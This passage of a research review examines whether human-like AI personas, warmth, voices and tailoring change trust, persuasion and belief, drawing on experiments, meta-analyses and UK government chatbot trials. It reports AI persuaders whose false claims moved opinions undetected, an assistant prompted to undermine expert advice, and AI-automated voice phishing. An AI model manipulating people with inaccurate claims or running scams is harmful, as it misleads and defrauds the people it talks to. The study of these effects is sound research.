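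The most human-like chatbot scored 0.386 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale than the least human-like one, about twice the effect of either bundle alone. Yet people sent the two chatbots almost exactly the same amount. The difference, Cohen's d, was 0.002 standard deviations. (Cohen's d is the gap between the averages of two groups. The d' of the acceptance test is also a gap in standard deviations, but between how right and how wrong answers look to users.)

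The researchers also ran an equivalence test, which ruled out any effect larger than 0.20 standard deviations. A Bayesian analysis found the data 12 to 35 times as likely if the cues had no effect on the amounts sent as if they had one. Trust ratings, which included an item on whether the chatbot's information was correct, didn't rise significantly across the whole sample either.

People did talk more to the most human-like chatbot, by 0.25 standard deviations. (The paper's text gives this figure for the number of messages, but a caption gives it for their average length.) The chatbot also wrote more, so each may have prompted the other to say more. A longer conversation contains more answers, so a persona could expose people to more errors even if it didn't make them more likely to believe each answer.

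The researchers think trust did not change because people did not see the human-like chatbot as more intelligent or competent. If they are right, a company should be more concerned about giving its chatbot a title like "AI pharmacist" than a name like Alex.

The paper also argues that the effects depend on culture. In Brazil, human-like cues made people more inclined to use the chatbot again, see it as a friend and say they trusted it. In Japan, the human-like design without the sociable manner had the opposite effect on all three. These results are exploratory. Only about 100 people used each chatbot in each country, so the study could reliably detect only effects of 0.40 standard deviations or more. The country analysis also involved 108 tests (six outcomes and three comparisons in six countries), of which about five would look significant by chance. In Japan, the combined cues did not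 significantly raise human-likeness ratings, which makes a Japanese backlash against human-likeness harder to explain.

Participants in different countries did differ clearly in how human-like they found the same chatbot. In the first study, participants in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria rated its human-likeness 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.29 in Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States. This gap may partly reflect how people answer questionnaires, since people in some countries choose the top of a scale more readily than in others.

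All the chatbots in the second study ran on GPT-4o, which is sociable by default, and they communicated only in text about undemanding subjects. The researchers wrote an analysis plan in advance but never formally registered it because of an upload problem. The most important limit for the question of belief is that the game measures whether people expect generosity from an agent, and perhaps how generous they feel towards it. A shopper who expects Alex to keep the points might send it nothing and still believe everything it says about refunds.

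### A warm tone against expert advice

In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people in Britain considered a fictional case about a coastal city planning a flood barrier called StormShield. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other services. Participants said whether they would approve that budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an AI assistant that had been instructed to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

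The assistant used the same counterarguments with everyone, but the warm version also praised the user's questions and added emojis, while the neutral version didn't. Half of each group also got explanations tailored to their work, studies or hobbies, with analogies from those fields.

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Initial approvers who switched to rejection |
|---|---|---|
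| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56% |

The assistant with neither warmth nor tailoring reduced confidence in the experts the most. Without tailoring, warmth reduced the assistant's effect by 7.7 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 14.3). With tailoring, warmth appeared to increase the effect by 4 points, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Averaged over both cases, warmth made no significant difference. The experiment therefore provides only tentative evidence that warmth can make an AI less persuasive, and no evidence that it makes one more persuasive.

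The researchers suggest that praise may have alerted people that the assistant was trying to persuade them. Tailoring may also have diluted the argument, because it added about 21 words per answer unrelated to floods.

Warmth had no visible effect on the decision itself. Across all rows of the table combined, 57% of initial approvers switched to rejection with a warm assistant and 57% with a neutral one. The margin of error on the difference is about 11 percentage points either way, so warmth could still have a modest effect.

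In their earlier factual quiz, the same three researchers had found that participants agreed more with a chatbot's wrong answers when it was warm. Participants in both experiments rated the warm version about 0.9 points warmer than the neutral one on a seven-point scale, so a smaller difference in warmth can't explain the different result. The task may explain it, because quiz participants had to choose among four options they knew little about, where a friendly tone might influence them, while StormShield participants had an expert assessment and a set of counterarguments to weigh.

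In every group, most people who had approved the budget turned against it after talking to the assistant, while only about 10% of those who had rejected it moved the other way. That is a lot of deference to an assistant that contradicted experts, but some people might have switched anyway, because the experiment had no group that reconsidered without an assistant. The assistant also ended its answers by encouraging users to re-evaluate the budget. The city was fictional, so participants had nothing personal at stake. Neither the experts nor the assistant was right, so the switches are evidence that the assistant influenced people, but not that it led them to a wrong decision.

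### Style and content

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) separated how an AI talks from what it talks about. They asked 240 people to rank three real pharmaceutical companies, with the names removed, as long-term investments. They had chosen companies that investors could reasonably rank in any order. An AI then argued for one of the six possible rankings, which the researchers had assigned in advance regardless of the participant's opinion, and participants ranked the companies again.

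For half the participants, the AI matched its style to their personality, as measured by a questionnaire. Extraverts, for example, got exclamation marks, emojis and a bold manner. The other half got plain sentences in a flat tone. Independently of this, half of all participants got arguments that drew on their circumstances and values, such as age, income, occupation and household. The evidence about the companies stayed the same.

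To measure influence, the researchers added up how many places each of the three companies in a participant's ranking was from its position in the AI's ranking. For example, if the AI ranks the companies A, B, C and a participant starts with B, A, C, then A and B are each one place out, so the distance is 2. If the participant then adopts the AI's order, the distance falls to 0, a move of 2 towards the AI's ranking.

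Arguments based on people's circumstances raised the share who changed their ranking, from 35% to 59%, and roughly doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). Matching the AI's style to the person had no reliable effect on rankings, although participants noticed it. This is evidence that a congenial manner isn't enough to change a decision. Introverts and extraverts got different styles, so the experiment didn't test the effect of giving everybody the same warm persona.

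The participants who received arguments about their own lives felt more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as more correct, trustworthy, intelligent or likeable. An experiment that relied only on trust ratings would have missed the effect. A person's income is relevant to how much risk to take, so participants weren't necessarily wrong to move towards the AI's ranking. But the researchers had fixed that ranking beforehand, and if they had chosen the reverse order, the AI would have used the same person's income and age to argue for it.

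Tailoring helped the AI stock adviser but not the StormShield assistant, probably because the stock adviser used personal facts as reasons for a choice, while StormShield's assistant used them as illustrations. An analogy with gardening may make a flood barrier easier to picture, but it doesn't give a gardener another reason to reject the budget.

A much larger project also suggests that content matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and people changed opinions on British policy questions. The AI systems had no face or voice, but they beat every group of human persuaders, including professional fundraisers and championship debaters. They shifted agreement 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours.

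In the part of the project most relevant to personas, the researchers restricted the AI to a human pace. The AI ordinarily wrote about 294 words per reply, almost at once. The restricted version wrote about 55 words and took about 92 seconds to send them, much like the debaters. People rated it 7.5 points more human-like out of 100, but it moved their opinions 4.2 points less, which made it about as persuasive as the debaters were after coaching.

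The restricted AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims seem to have persuaded people too. People could barely tell when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of just 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The restriction changed the length, speed and content of replies together, so the results can't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. They do show that making a system seem more human can weaken its influence if the change also reduces what the system has time to tell people.

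Delayed replies were also among Alex's human-like features. Speech may slow a conversation in a similar way, since a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say aloud and most people could read it faster. If Maya argued at length aloud, she would have to make fewer points or take more of her listeners' time.

Text conversations with an AI, without a face or voice, also changed how much money people donated. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after an online conversation. Talking to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat. Text conversations with professional fundraisers, from a firm that had collected for the same charity, raised it by 7 pence. Any extra persuasion from a face or voice would add to an already large effect.

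### Persuasion by voice

The earlier experiments on accent and pitch measured how people rated pre-recorded statements. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, Busby and colleagues (2026) used live telephone calls in which AI agents tried to change the minds of 4,300 people on an assigned political topic. The agents all followed the same prompt, but the researchers randomly gave each one a male- or female-sounding voice. This isolates the effect of voice better than comparing human speakers would, because men and women also tend to argue differently.

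Overall, whether the voice sounded male or female made no difference to how far people changed their minds. But female-sounding voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clashed with stereotypes about women, while male-sounding voices were no less persuasive when they defied stereotypes about men. So a company can't expect a female Maya to be generally more or less persuasive than a male one, but the choice might matter for some messages. *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025) cites other evidence suggesting that an AI's assigned gender can affect people's willingness to donate money.

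Everyone in the telephone experiment heard a voice, so the experiment can't show whether speech persuades more than text. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. It had 616 people talk aloud with a language model about the merits of feminism. The model argued for feminism, argued against it or took no side. Opinions moved towards whichever side the model took, and they moved further when it argued in favour. A speaking AI can therefore change opinions on a divisive subject in both directions, though the difference suggests that its success depends on the position it defends.

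Fraud is the most obvious way that misplaced trust in a voice can cost people money. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 American adults recordings or transcripts of scam calls. According to *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, the best predictor of whether people would comply was how persuasive they found the caller, regardless of whether they thought the caller was human or AI. Frequent AI users were no better at recognising an artificial voice than people who had never used AI.

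The link between persuasiveness and compliance is close to circular, because people who would do what a caller asks will naturally describe the caller as persuasive. The link also doesn't show whether people who thought the caller was a machine were safer, since persuasiveness could matter in both groups even if one complied less often. Judging a recorded scenario is also easier and calmer than handling a real call.

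### When people have reason to distrust the AI

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested whether people discount advice once they have a reason to doubt its source, which could make a persona matter less. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30.

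The chatbot was just as influential in a version of the experiment where the researchers presented it as a bank's service and disclosed that the bank had an interest in the choice. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people towards the fund they were promoting, but significantly less effectively than the chatbot.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the acceptance test because it shows the same kind of adviser both helping and harming. But it didn't vary the chatbot's persona, so it can't show whether a persona would make people follow such an adviser more readily.

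A more pointed warning had some effect in politics. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT, which tried to correct an economic misconception they held. Some first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their own party. This message lowered their trust in AI and weakened the correction by 28% compared with a neutral message. When the AI is right, as it was here, such a warning leaves people holding more of their mistaken belief.

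Stated attitudes may be a poor guide in money decisions too. In *What is the role of preferences in learning from advice*, Musso and Kappes (2023) asked people whether they would prefer a human or an AI adviser, then measured how much of the advice they used in an investment game with real payments. Participants, 138 in one experiment and 578 in another, received human or AI advice over 32 or 26 rounds. In 2026 investment experiments from the same university, now City St George's, University of London, people's stated distrust of AI did not reduce its influence on them.

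These results make the rating experiments harder to interpret. If people can distrust an adviser and follow its advice anyway, a face that leaves trust ratings unchanged might still change what people do, and a face that lowers them might not reduce a company's sales. The null result from the trust game is therefore more informative than a null result from a questionnaire, even though sending points to a chatbot is an unusual way to show belief.

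### Effects over weeks and months

Most experiments measure people minutes after they interact with the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, which was small but statistically distinguishable from zero. The human persuaders' effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The donation experiment had no detectable effect about four and a half months later, when people had a new chance to give.

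One conversation therefore has a limited long-term effect on what people think. But people who use a voice assistant every day have many conversations with it, and time to grow attached to it or tired of it. In 2025, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI studied daily use in a four-week randomised trial. They assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT every day through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

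The trial measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Voice modes at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. People who spent more time with the chatbot, in any mode, tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum, so lonely people may have sought out the chatbot more, and the trial can't establish that heavy use made anyone lonely.

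The study also did not test whether people believed the chatbot's answers. Over a month, a user might catch enough mistakes to become wary of a pleasant voice, or become so used to it that they stop checking the answers. To find out, researchers would need to run a trial of similar length and plant errors in the first and last weeks.

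## What reviews of many studies find, and why results disagree

A meta-analysis puts the results of many studies on a common scale and averages them, usually giving more weight to larger studies. This can help when experiments differ, such as when a photograph has no effect in one and a voice has a small effect in another. The published averages on human-like design also conflict, partly because many of them don't measure the effect of adding a face or a voice.

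### Two averages from 2021

*Talking body* summarises two meta-analyses from 2021 that both found a positive effect on trust. One combined 78 studies of robots, with about 6,000 participants, and found a medium-sized effect (conventionally about half a standard deviation). The other covered service robots, chatbots and other agents, using 108 samples with about 11,000 people in total.

The second result is weaker than it sounds. Only 24 of the samples, with 2,365 people, measured trust. In those samples, how human-like customers found an agent correlated only weakly with how much they trusted it (0.19), so one accounted for less than 4% of the variation in the other. Human-likeness correlated much more strongly with likeability (0.53).

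Results also varied widely around that average. After allowing for chance, the researchers estimated that the true correlation in most settings lies between −0.40 and 0.78. If these correlations follow a bell curve, about a third are negative, meaning that in those settings people who found the agent more human-like tended to trust it less.

Publication bias may have inflated even the 0.19. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect, and a small study usually reaches statistical significance only if its result happens to be large. In the service meta-analysis, the simple average was 0.35, but it fell to 0.17 once larger samples counted for more. Smaller samples had therefore tended to find stronger correlations, as they would if the disappointing ones had stayed in a drawer. (The final 0.19 includes a correction for imprecise questionnaires, but not for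 missing studies.)

The researchers also calculated how many unpublished null results it would take to make each correlation only barely significant. For trust it would take 23, which is below the minimum of 130 set by a common rule of thumb for this many samples. They judged publication bias unlikely because most of the relationships they tested met the minimum and their plots of the results looked symmetrical. Unpublished studies also found a stronger link than published ones between human-likeness and wanting to use the agent, which counts against bias, but that comparison included only six unpublished samples.

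Both meta-analyses are now mainly of historical interest, because most of the machines they covered could not converse freely. In 20 of the 30 service samples that measured whether people wanted to use the agent, participants saw only pictures or videos, so they could form an impression of the agent but couldn't ask it a question and decide whether to believe the answer.

### Reviews that include newer systems

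*The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust*, by Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, pooled 62 studies with 18,878 people and found a moderate positive correlation between human-like features and trust. It reports separate moderate correlations for movement, personality and voice, but does not list one for appearance. The overall link was stronger for agents without a physical body than for robots, and stronger when people dealt with the agent remotely. Older robot studies may therefore understate the link for an on-screen assistant like Maya.

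*Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of 40 publications up to December 2024, reports that human-like features make chatbots seem more human, which is associated with more trust. However, it counts intelligence as one of those features, along with empathy, social presence and interactivity. A chatbot that gives more intelligent replies may deserve more trust, so part of this correlation could reflect users' good judgement. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, also name anthropomorphism as one of the characteristics that influence whether people accept AI, based on data from more than 119,000 people. But their measure of acceptance combines favourable attitudes with decisions to use a system, and someone can like and use a chatbot while doubting much of what it says.

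*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, the systematic review that found only five papers on human-like features, reports less favourable results. It screened 1,565 articles from 2023 to mid-2025 and kept 33, most of which concerned explanations of AI decisions. Four of the five papers on human-like features were experiments. In one, a mismatch between an agent's voice and its appearance did not change trusting behaviour. In another, people trusted human-like explanations no more than other explanations. The third tested whether presenting an adviser as human changed people's use of its advice, and found an effect only after adjusting for how competent the adviser seemed. In the fourth, the effect depended on the type of cue. The fifth paper, which studied people who already used a voice assistant, had the only unqualified positive result. Those who saw the assistant as more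 human-like had more trust in its integrity.

In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested instead whether people respond differently to an AI and to a human who does the job equally well. In 18 studies of behaviour, such as taking a risk on a partner or relying on one, the difference was −0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.12). The data were about 13 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. In 25 studies of trust ratings, the AI scored 0.11 standard deviations lower. This was not statistically significant, but the data did not rule out a difference.

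A real person is as human-like as a partner can be, so if replacing a machine with a person doesn't change how much people rely on their partner, adding a synthetic face probably won't change it much either, at least on average. This inference is loose because the studies changed who people thought they were dealing with, sometimes without changing the partner's appearance. When a company adds a face to its chatbot, the appearance changes but users still think they're dealing with a machine. The results also varied between studies by more than chance would explain.

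### Seeing a machine as human and making it look human

Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate studies that vary an AI's design from studies that measure how human-like users find it. The positive results from the service meta-analysis, *Bridging the trust gap* and the voice-assistant survey all link a user's impression to the same user's trust. Someone who likes technology may rate both highly. In the systematic review, experiments in which researchers controlled the human-like features had mixed results. In Reani's study of an investment chatbot, the human-like cues had no significant effect on trust, but perceived human-likeness was clearly linked to trust in the same sample.

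Even if impressions cause trust, a single cue may have little effect. In the service meta-analysis, an agent's voice had a correlation of 0.33 with how human the agent seemed, which in turn had a correlation of 0.19 with trust. If both correlations were entirely causal, and a voice affected trust only by making the agent seem human, the correlation between voice and trust would be about 0.06 (0.33 × 0.19). An experiment would need roughly 2,000 people to detect an effect that small reliably. The five papers on human-like features in the systematic review averaged about a tenth as many. Studies that small would often miss the effect, and those that found it would tend to exaggerate it, so some of the disagreement between them could be due to chance.

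### Ratings, comparisons and imagined encounters

Another possible reason for the disagreement is that how much people say they trust an AI differs from how they act. Of the 33 papers in the systematic review, 24 measured trust only by asking people, and two measured only behaviour. That is about the same proportion as in an earlier review of studies from 2011 to 2021, so the arrival of chatbots hasn't changed how researchers usually measure trust.

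Trust ratings and behaviour can give different results within a single experiment. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that shows the evidence behind a language model's claims about scholarly papers. When participants used the tool, they trusted the model less, by 0.44 standard deviations, but relied on its answers about as much. However, the study had only 26 participants and could easily have missed a moderate change in reliance. In the much larger meta-analysis by Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, ratings and behaviour gave similar averages, but ratings varied more from study to study. The choice of measure may therefore do more to explain why results vary between studies than why one average is positive and another is zero.

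Results may also depend on whether each participant sees one version of a system or several. In *The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients' Perceived Anthropomorphism*, people used several versions of a health chatbot and rated those with human-like wording as more human than those with machine-like wording (4.83 against 3.76). When Kellij and Kerstholt compared similar styles but showed each person only one, the gap was 0.23 points on a five-point scale. The two studies also used different chatbots, tasks and questionnaires, so the comparison is only suggestive.

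The meta-analysis of AI and human partners gives this explanation less support. Whether participants met both partners or only one was not a robust influence on how likeable or competent the AI seemed. But people don't need a human for comparison to know that a partner labelled "AI" isn't a person. Judging whether a drawing looks more human than an icon is subtler, so seeing the two side by side could matter more.

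Having participants imagine a conversation affected results more clearly than having them compare versions. When participants only read about an AI and imagined talking to it, they rated qualities such as its empathy and attention to their needs well below a human's. In studies with a live exchange, the difference was not significant. Experiments that ask people to imagine a dental implant, or to watch somebody else talk to a chatbot, may therefore partly measure what people expect of machines in general.

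### Warmth, stakes, errors and novelty

Cues also differ in what they suggest about a system. The fourth experiment in the systematic review found that warmth earned more trust than competence when a chatbot was human-like, but less when it was machine-like. Averaging the results for both chatbots would hide this difference. The finding also suggests that a designer can't assume a friendly tone will work equally well with Maya's face and with a plain text box.

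Schimmelpfennig's team suggested that their human-like chatbot gained no extra trust because it didn't seem more competent. The pooled comparison with humans complicates that explanation, because people rated AI partners 0.46 standard deviations less competent than equally capable humans but relied on them about as much. However, the two averages came from different studies, so the people who gave the lower ratings may not be the ones who relied on AI as much. In studies where the AI and the human looked alike, the gap in perceived competence was no longer significant. Looking human may therefore make a machine seem more capable, but this should be tested directly.

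There is less evidence on how stakes affect trust. In the service meta-analysis, human-likeness correlated more strongly with wanting to use an agent for "critical" services (0.43) than for others (0.30). But the difference disappeared after accounting for other features of the studies, and the "critical" services included everyday tasks such as buying tickets and booking hotel rooms. One experiment in the systematic review tested stakes more directly. It found that the same errors made trust collapse abruptly when the stakes were high, while people often kept trusting the system when the stakes were lower.

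Whether the system makes mistakes during the study matters for a similar reason. Of the two papers on errors in the systematic review, one found that late errors damaged trust more and the other found that early errors did. Both found that trust could recover fairly quickly if the system then performed well. These findings show that measured trust can depend on when researchers ask about it. They don't show whether a face reduces the damage errors do to trust, because the review classes both papers as studies of errors. If a face's early advantage fades with experience, as HATEM predicts, two studies of the same avatar could disagree because one measured trust before the first mistake and the other after many.

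In the service meta-analysis, later studies found a stronger link between human-likeness and wanting to use an agent. If people responded socially to machines only while the machines were new, as Heyselaar proposed, the link should have weakened over the years. However, improvements in robots could explain the trend, since a human-like face may be more appealing on a machine that works.

People seem to grow more accepting of AI as it becomes familiar. Li and colleagues describe a small and decreasing reluctance to accept it. In customer service, however, Miederer, Roschk and Hosseinpour (2026), in *Agent‐Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, note that customers still tend to react more negatively to automated agents than to human ones. Neither finding shows how one person responds over time to hearing the same voice every day. The voice-assistant survey included experienced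 users, but people who dislike an assistant tend to stop using it, so those who remain may be the ones who warmed to it.

### What an average can hide

Even if a meta-analysis solved all these problems and found that faces raise trust ratings by exactly half a point, it wouldn't show whether faces lead people to trust AI answers too much. The invented ratings below, on a seven-point scale, represent people who use either an accurate system or an inaccurate one.

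| | Accurate system | Inaccurate system | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Photograph | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Cartoon | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Animated figure | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 |

The photograph and the cartoon each raise average trust by half a point, so a meta-analysis would count them as equally successful. With the photograph, people trust both systems more but distinguish between them as well as they did with plain text. The cartoon raises trust only in the inaccurate system, which halves the gap in trust between the two. The animated figure also halves the gap but leaves average trust unchanged, so a meta-analysis would record it as having no effect.

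Real experiments have produced similar patterns. Gaiser and Utz's smart speaker, like the cartoon, raised belief mainly in false answers. In Carter's periscope task, the most useful voice was the one that rose when the advice was bad, but a meta-analyst with only the trust ratings would have recorded it as having no effect.

Statistical corrections can't recover this information if the original studies never varied accuracy or never recorded it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports several checks on its pooled result. The overall effect stayed non-significant whichever study the researchers left out. One test suggested that the results might be lopsided, which can happen when studies are missing, but a second method detected no missing studies, and the researchers attributed the first result to the small number of studies and the differences between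 them. Such checks can show whether an average is stable, but a meta-analyst would need each study's hit and false-alarm rates to find out whether a face impairs judgement.

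## What governments found when they tested and launched assistants

People with a question about a visa, a pension or a tax bill have only one government to ask, whereas a shopper who gets a wrong answer from Maya can shop elsewhere. Britain's government has kept its helplines open alongside its new chatbot, according to its launch statement, *Millions to get faster easier access to government support* (2026). But a caller who doubts the chatbot is still asking the same organisation, and the government hopes the chatbot will reduce the number of calls.

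A government's name also lends authority to an answer, even without a face or voice. Britain's Government Digital Service, which runs the government website GOV.UK, began testing a chatbot there in 2023. It reported in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) that some users dismissed the risk of errors because they found GOV.UK so credible. Their trust in the website was reasonable because it publishes the official guidance, but a chatbot can summarise that guidance incorrectly.

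Those mistakes can be expensive. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which explains tax to people who can't afford an adviser, tested the finished chatbot in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes how the group asked whether someone who gave a house to their sister would owe capital gains tax, and the chatbot answered that no tax would arise. The rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver could face a large bill. Taxpayers remain responsible for getting their tax right, even if the chatbot gave them the wrong answer.

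### A cartoon called Arthur

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research organisation that began as a unit of the British government, ran an early randomised trial of chatbot designs with the charity Nesta in November 2023. BIT's *AI chatbots in public services* (2023) reports the results for 5,019 UK adults.

Each participant did two tasks using a government web page. In one, a landlord had just raised the rent by 35%, three months into a one-year fixed-term tenancy. Participants answered three multiple-choice questions about whether the landlord needed their agreement, when the increase could legally take effect and what they should do next. The other task was about constipation in a child and also had three multiple-choice questions, so the total score across both tasks was out of six.

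The control group had only the web page. The other four groups also had a chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model with instructions to answer from that page. The basic bot sat in the corner of the screen and opened automatically after 15 seconds if the user ignored it. The cartoon bot worked the same way but showed a character and invited users to "Ask Arthur". The third bot filled the top of the page. The fourth looked like the third, but its first message explained how it was programmed and warned about the limits of AI advice.

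| | No bot | Basic | Cartoon | Whole page | Whole page with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,090 | 1,026 | 1,014 | 975 | 914 |
| Found the information trustworthy | 92% | 92% | 92% | 90% | 89% |
| Found the information friendly | 87% | 89% | 88% | 87% | 88% |
| Were confident in their own answers | 78% | 79% | 77% | 76% | 75% |
| Reported no difficulty with the tasks | 62% | 67% | 64% | 69% | 68% |
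| Wanted government to use AI for such problems | 63% | 75% | 72% | 77% | 77% |

Overall, people who had access to a bot got slightly fewer questions right than people who had only the web page. BIT reviewed the conversations and found that the bots had not given inaccurate information, so the lower scores don't show overreliance as the acceptance test defines it. The researchers suggest that the bots distracted people from a short, clear page that already contained the answers. People who wrote to a bot scored higher than those who ignored it, but they may have been more conscientious.

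BIT also warns that people trust such tools and make less effort. The trial gives this little support. About 60% of the people who saw a bot never wrote to it, and those who did spent longer on the tasks than those who didn't.

Comparing the basic bot with Arthur, the cartoon bot, comes close to isolating the effect of a persona, because the two worked in the same way. About a thousand people saw each. In both groups, 92% found the information trustworthy, and the margin of error on the difference is about 2.4 percentage points. Arthur didn't score higher than the basic bot on any measure in the table, even friendliness. General trust in AI differed by three points between the groups, which could easily be chance.

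The comparison is less informative about people who talked to Arthur, because fewer than a third of those who saw either corner bot wrote to it. If Arthur had raised trust by five points among the people who used it, the average for the whole group would have risen by only about a point and a half, which the trial could easily have missed. Participants also rated "the information", which included the government page, and the page alone already had a trust rating of 92%. The trial therefore shows that adding a cartoon and a name to a corner of a trusted website doesn't noticeably raise trust in that website's information. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial doesn't show whether people would believe more of them from Arthur, and it didn't test a face that moves or speaks.

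After the tasks, participants rated how far they agreed that AI is trustworthy. In the control group, 46% rated it as trustworthy, compared with 53% to 56% in the two corner-bot groups and 59% in both whole-page groups. A later article by BIT gives 56% without a bot and 63% with one, so the size of the rise is uncertain. The warning made no difference to these ratings. With about 900 people in each whole-page group, the trial could have missed a four-point change but probably not a ten-point one.

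BIT concludes that exposure to a chatbot changes attitudes more than knowledge of its risks does. That is plausible, but participants were asked about AI in general, and a warning about one chatbot needn't change anyone's opinion of flood alerts or home security systems. The warning was also the bot's first message, and people who went straight to the web page may have skipped it. These bots gave accurate answers, so a warning that reduced trust in them wouldn't have made anyone's trust better calibrated.

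### Trust before anyone has asked a question

Survey experiments measure how much people would trust a government chatbot they have not used. The public administration researcher Naomi Aoki published one of the first in 2020, based on an online survey in Japan. Respondents trusted the idea of chatbot answers moderately less for questions about parental support than for those about sorting household waste. Telling people that the chatbot would give quicker or more consistent answers raised their trust slightly.

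The distinction seems sensible, because rules about which bin takes glass are fixed, while advice for a struggling parent may require judgement, which people think machines lack. But no one in the survey saw any answers, so the result describes only what people expected. A city that saw lower trust in its parenting chatbot might give it a warmer persona to raise trust, which would do harm if the chatbot really were worse at those questions.

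In a 2021 survey experiment on plans for nursing care, Aoki found that people trusted AI more when they were assured that humans remained part of the decision. Laszlo Horvath and colleagues found that people preferred human involvement in a British survey experiment on permit applications, published in 2023. Both experiments concern decisions by public bodies, which people may judge differently from information given by an assistant. They suggest that offering to pass a question to an official could reassure people more than a friendly face would, though neither experiment compared the two.

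BIT's survey in Britain found that attitudes varied by subject, as in Japan. 28% thought AI should not be used for council requests, compared with 46% for healthcare, 50% for legal services and 62% for emergencies. Yet when the researchers asked about specific uses, people were most willing to trust an AI app that sent emergency alerts, such as flood warnings. A flood warning and an emergency call are very different tasks, so a general question about AI in "emergencies" doesn't reliably show what people think of either one.

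### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service's chatbot, gives much better evidence about accuracy than these surveys because people asked it their own questions. When someone asks about childcare support, for example, the system searches GOV.UK for relevant pages and passes them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. This makes errors less likely, but the search can still miss a page and the model can still misread one.

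The first version ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. After tests inside government and with a dozen members of the public, the team invited 1,000 people to try it. In a survey with 157 responses, nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. Experts judged the answers less accurate than GOV.UK needed.

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two later public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, another 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK phone app over four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met every standard for published GOV.UK content, and many of the answers they marked inaccurate dealt with part of a question correctly but left out the rest.

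#### Why it had an avatar

The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes a web version of the chatbot with an avatar, animations, an emoji in the welcome message and the label "experimental". The designers wanted people to see that the product was new, that the exchange would be informal and that it would work like other chat products. They also wanted it to look different from the rest of GOV.UK, whose typeface, colours and crown logo assure people that they are reading official information.

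The designers used an avatar for an unusual purpose, to stop people from transferring all their trust in GOV.UK to a less reliable product. A company, by contrast, might give Maya a face so that customers trust her more. In testing, the crown logo made users see the tool as trustworthy, while yellow made it feel friendlier. The team tried many avatars, avoiding robot and magic imagery, which can hide how the technology works, and looked for a friendly face to go with a clear explanation.

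The published results don't show whether the visual break had the intended effect. If people respond to a friendly chatbot as Yazan's participants responded to the warm one, the avatar and emoji could make them more willing to accept its answers, even if the "experimental" label makes them more careful. The designers tested versions with different logos and styles but have not published how often people accepted wrong answers from each.

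Some users believed that answers from GOV.UK could not be wrong, that errors could come only from badly worded questions, or that they would spot any errors themselves. A short warning on the start page did not correct these beliefs well enough, and neither did a separate page before the chat. The team then put the warnings into the chat as a series of timed messages, with a choice between "I understand" and "tell me more". They also explained that a language model can present false information confidently.

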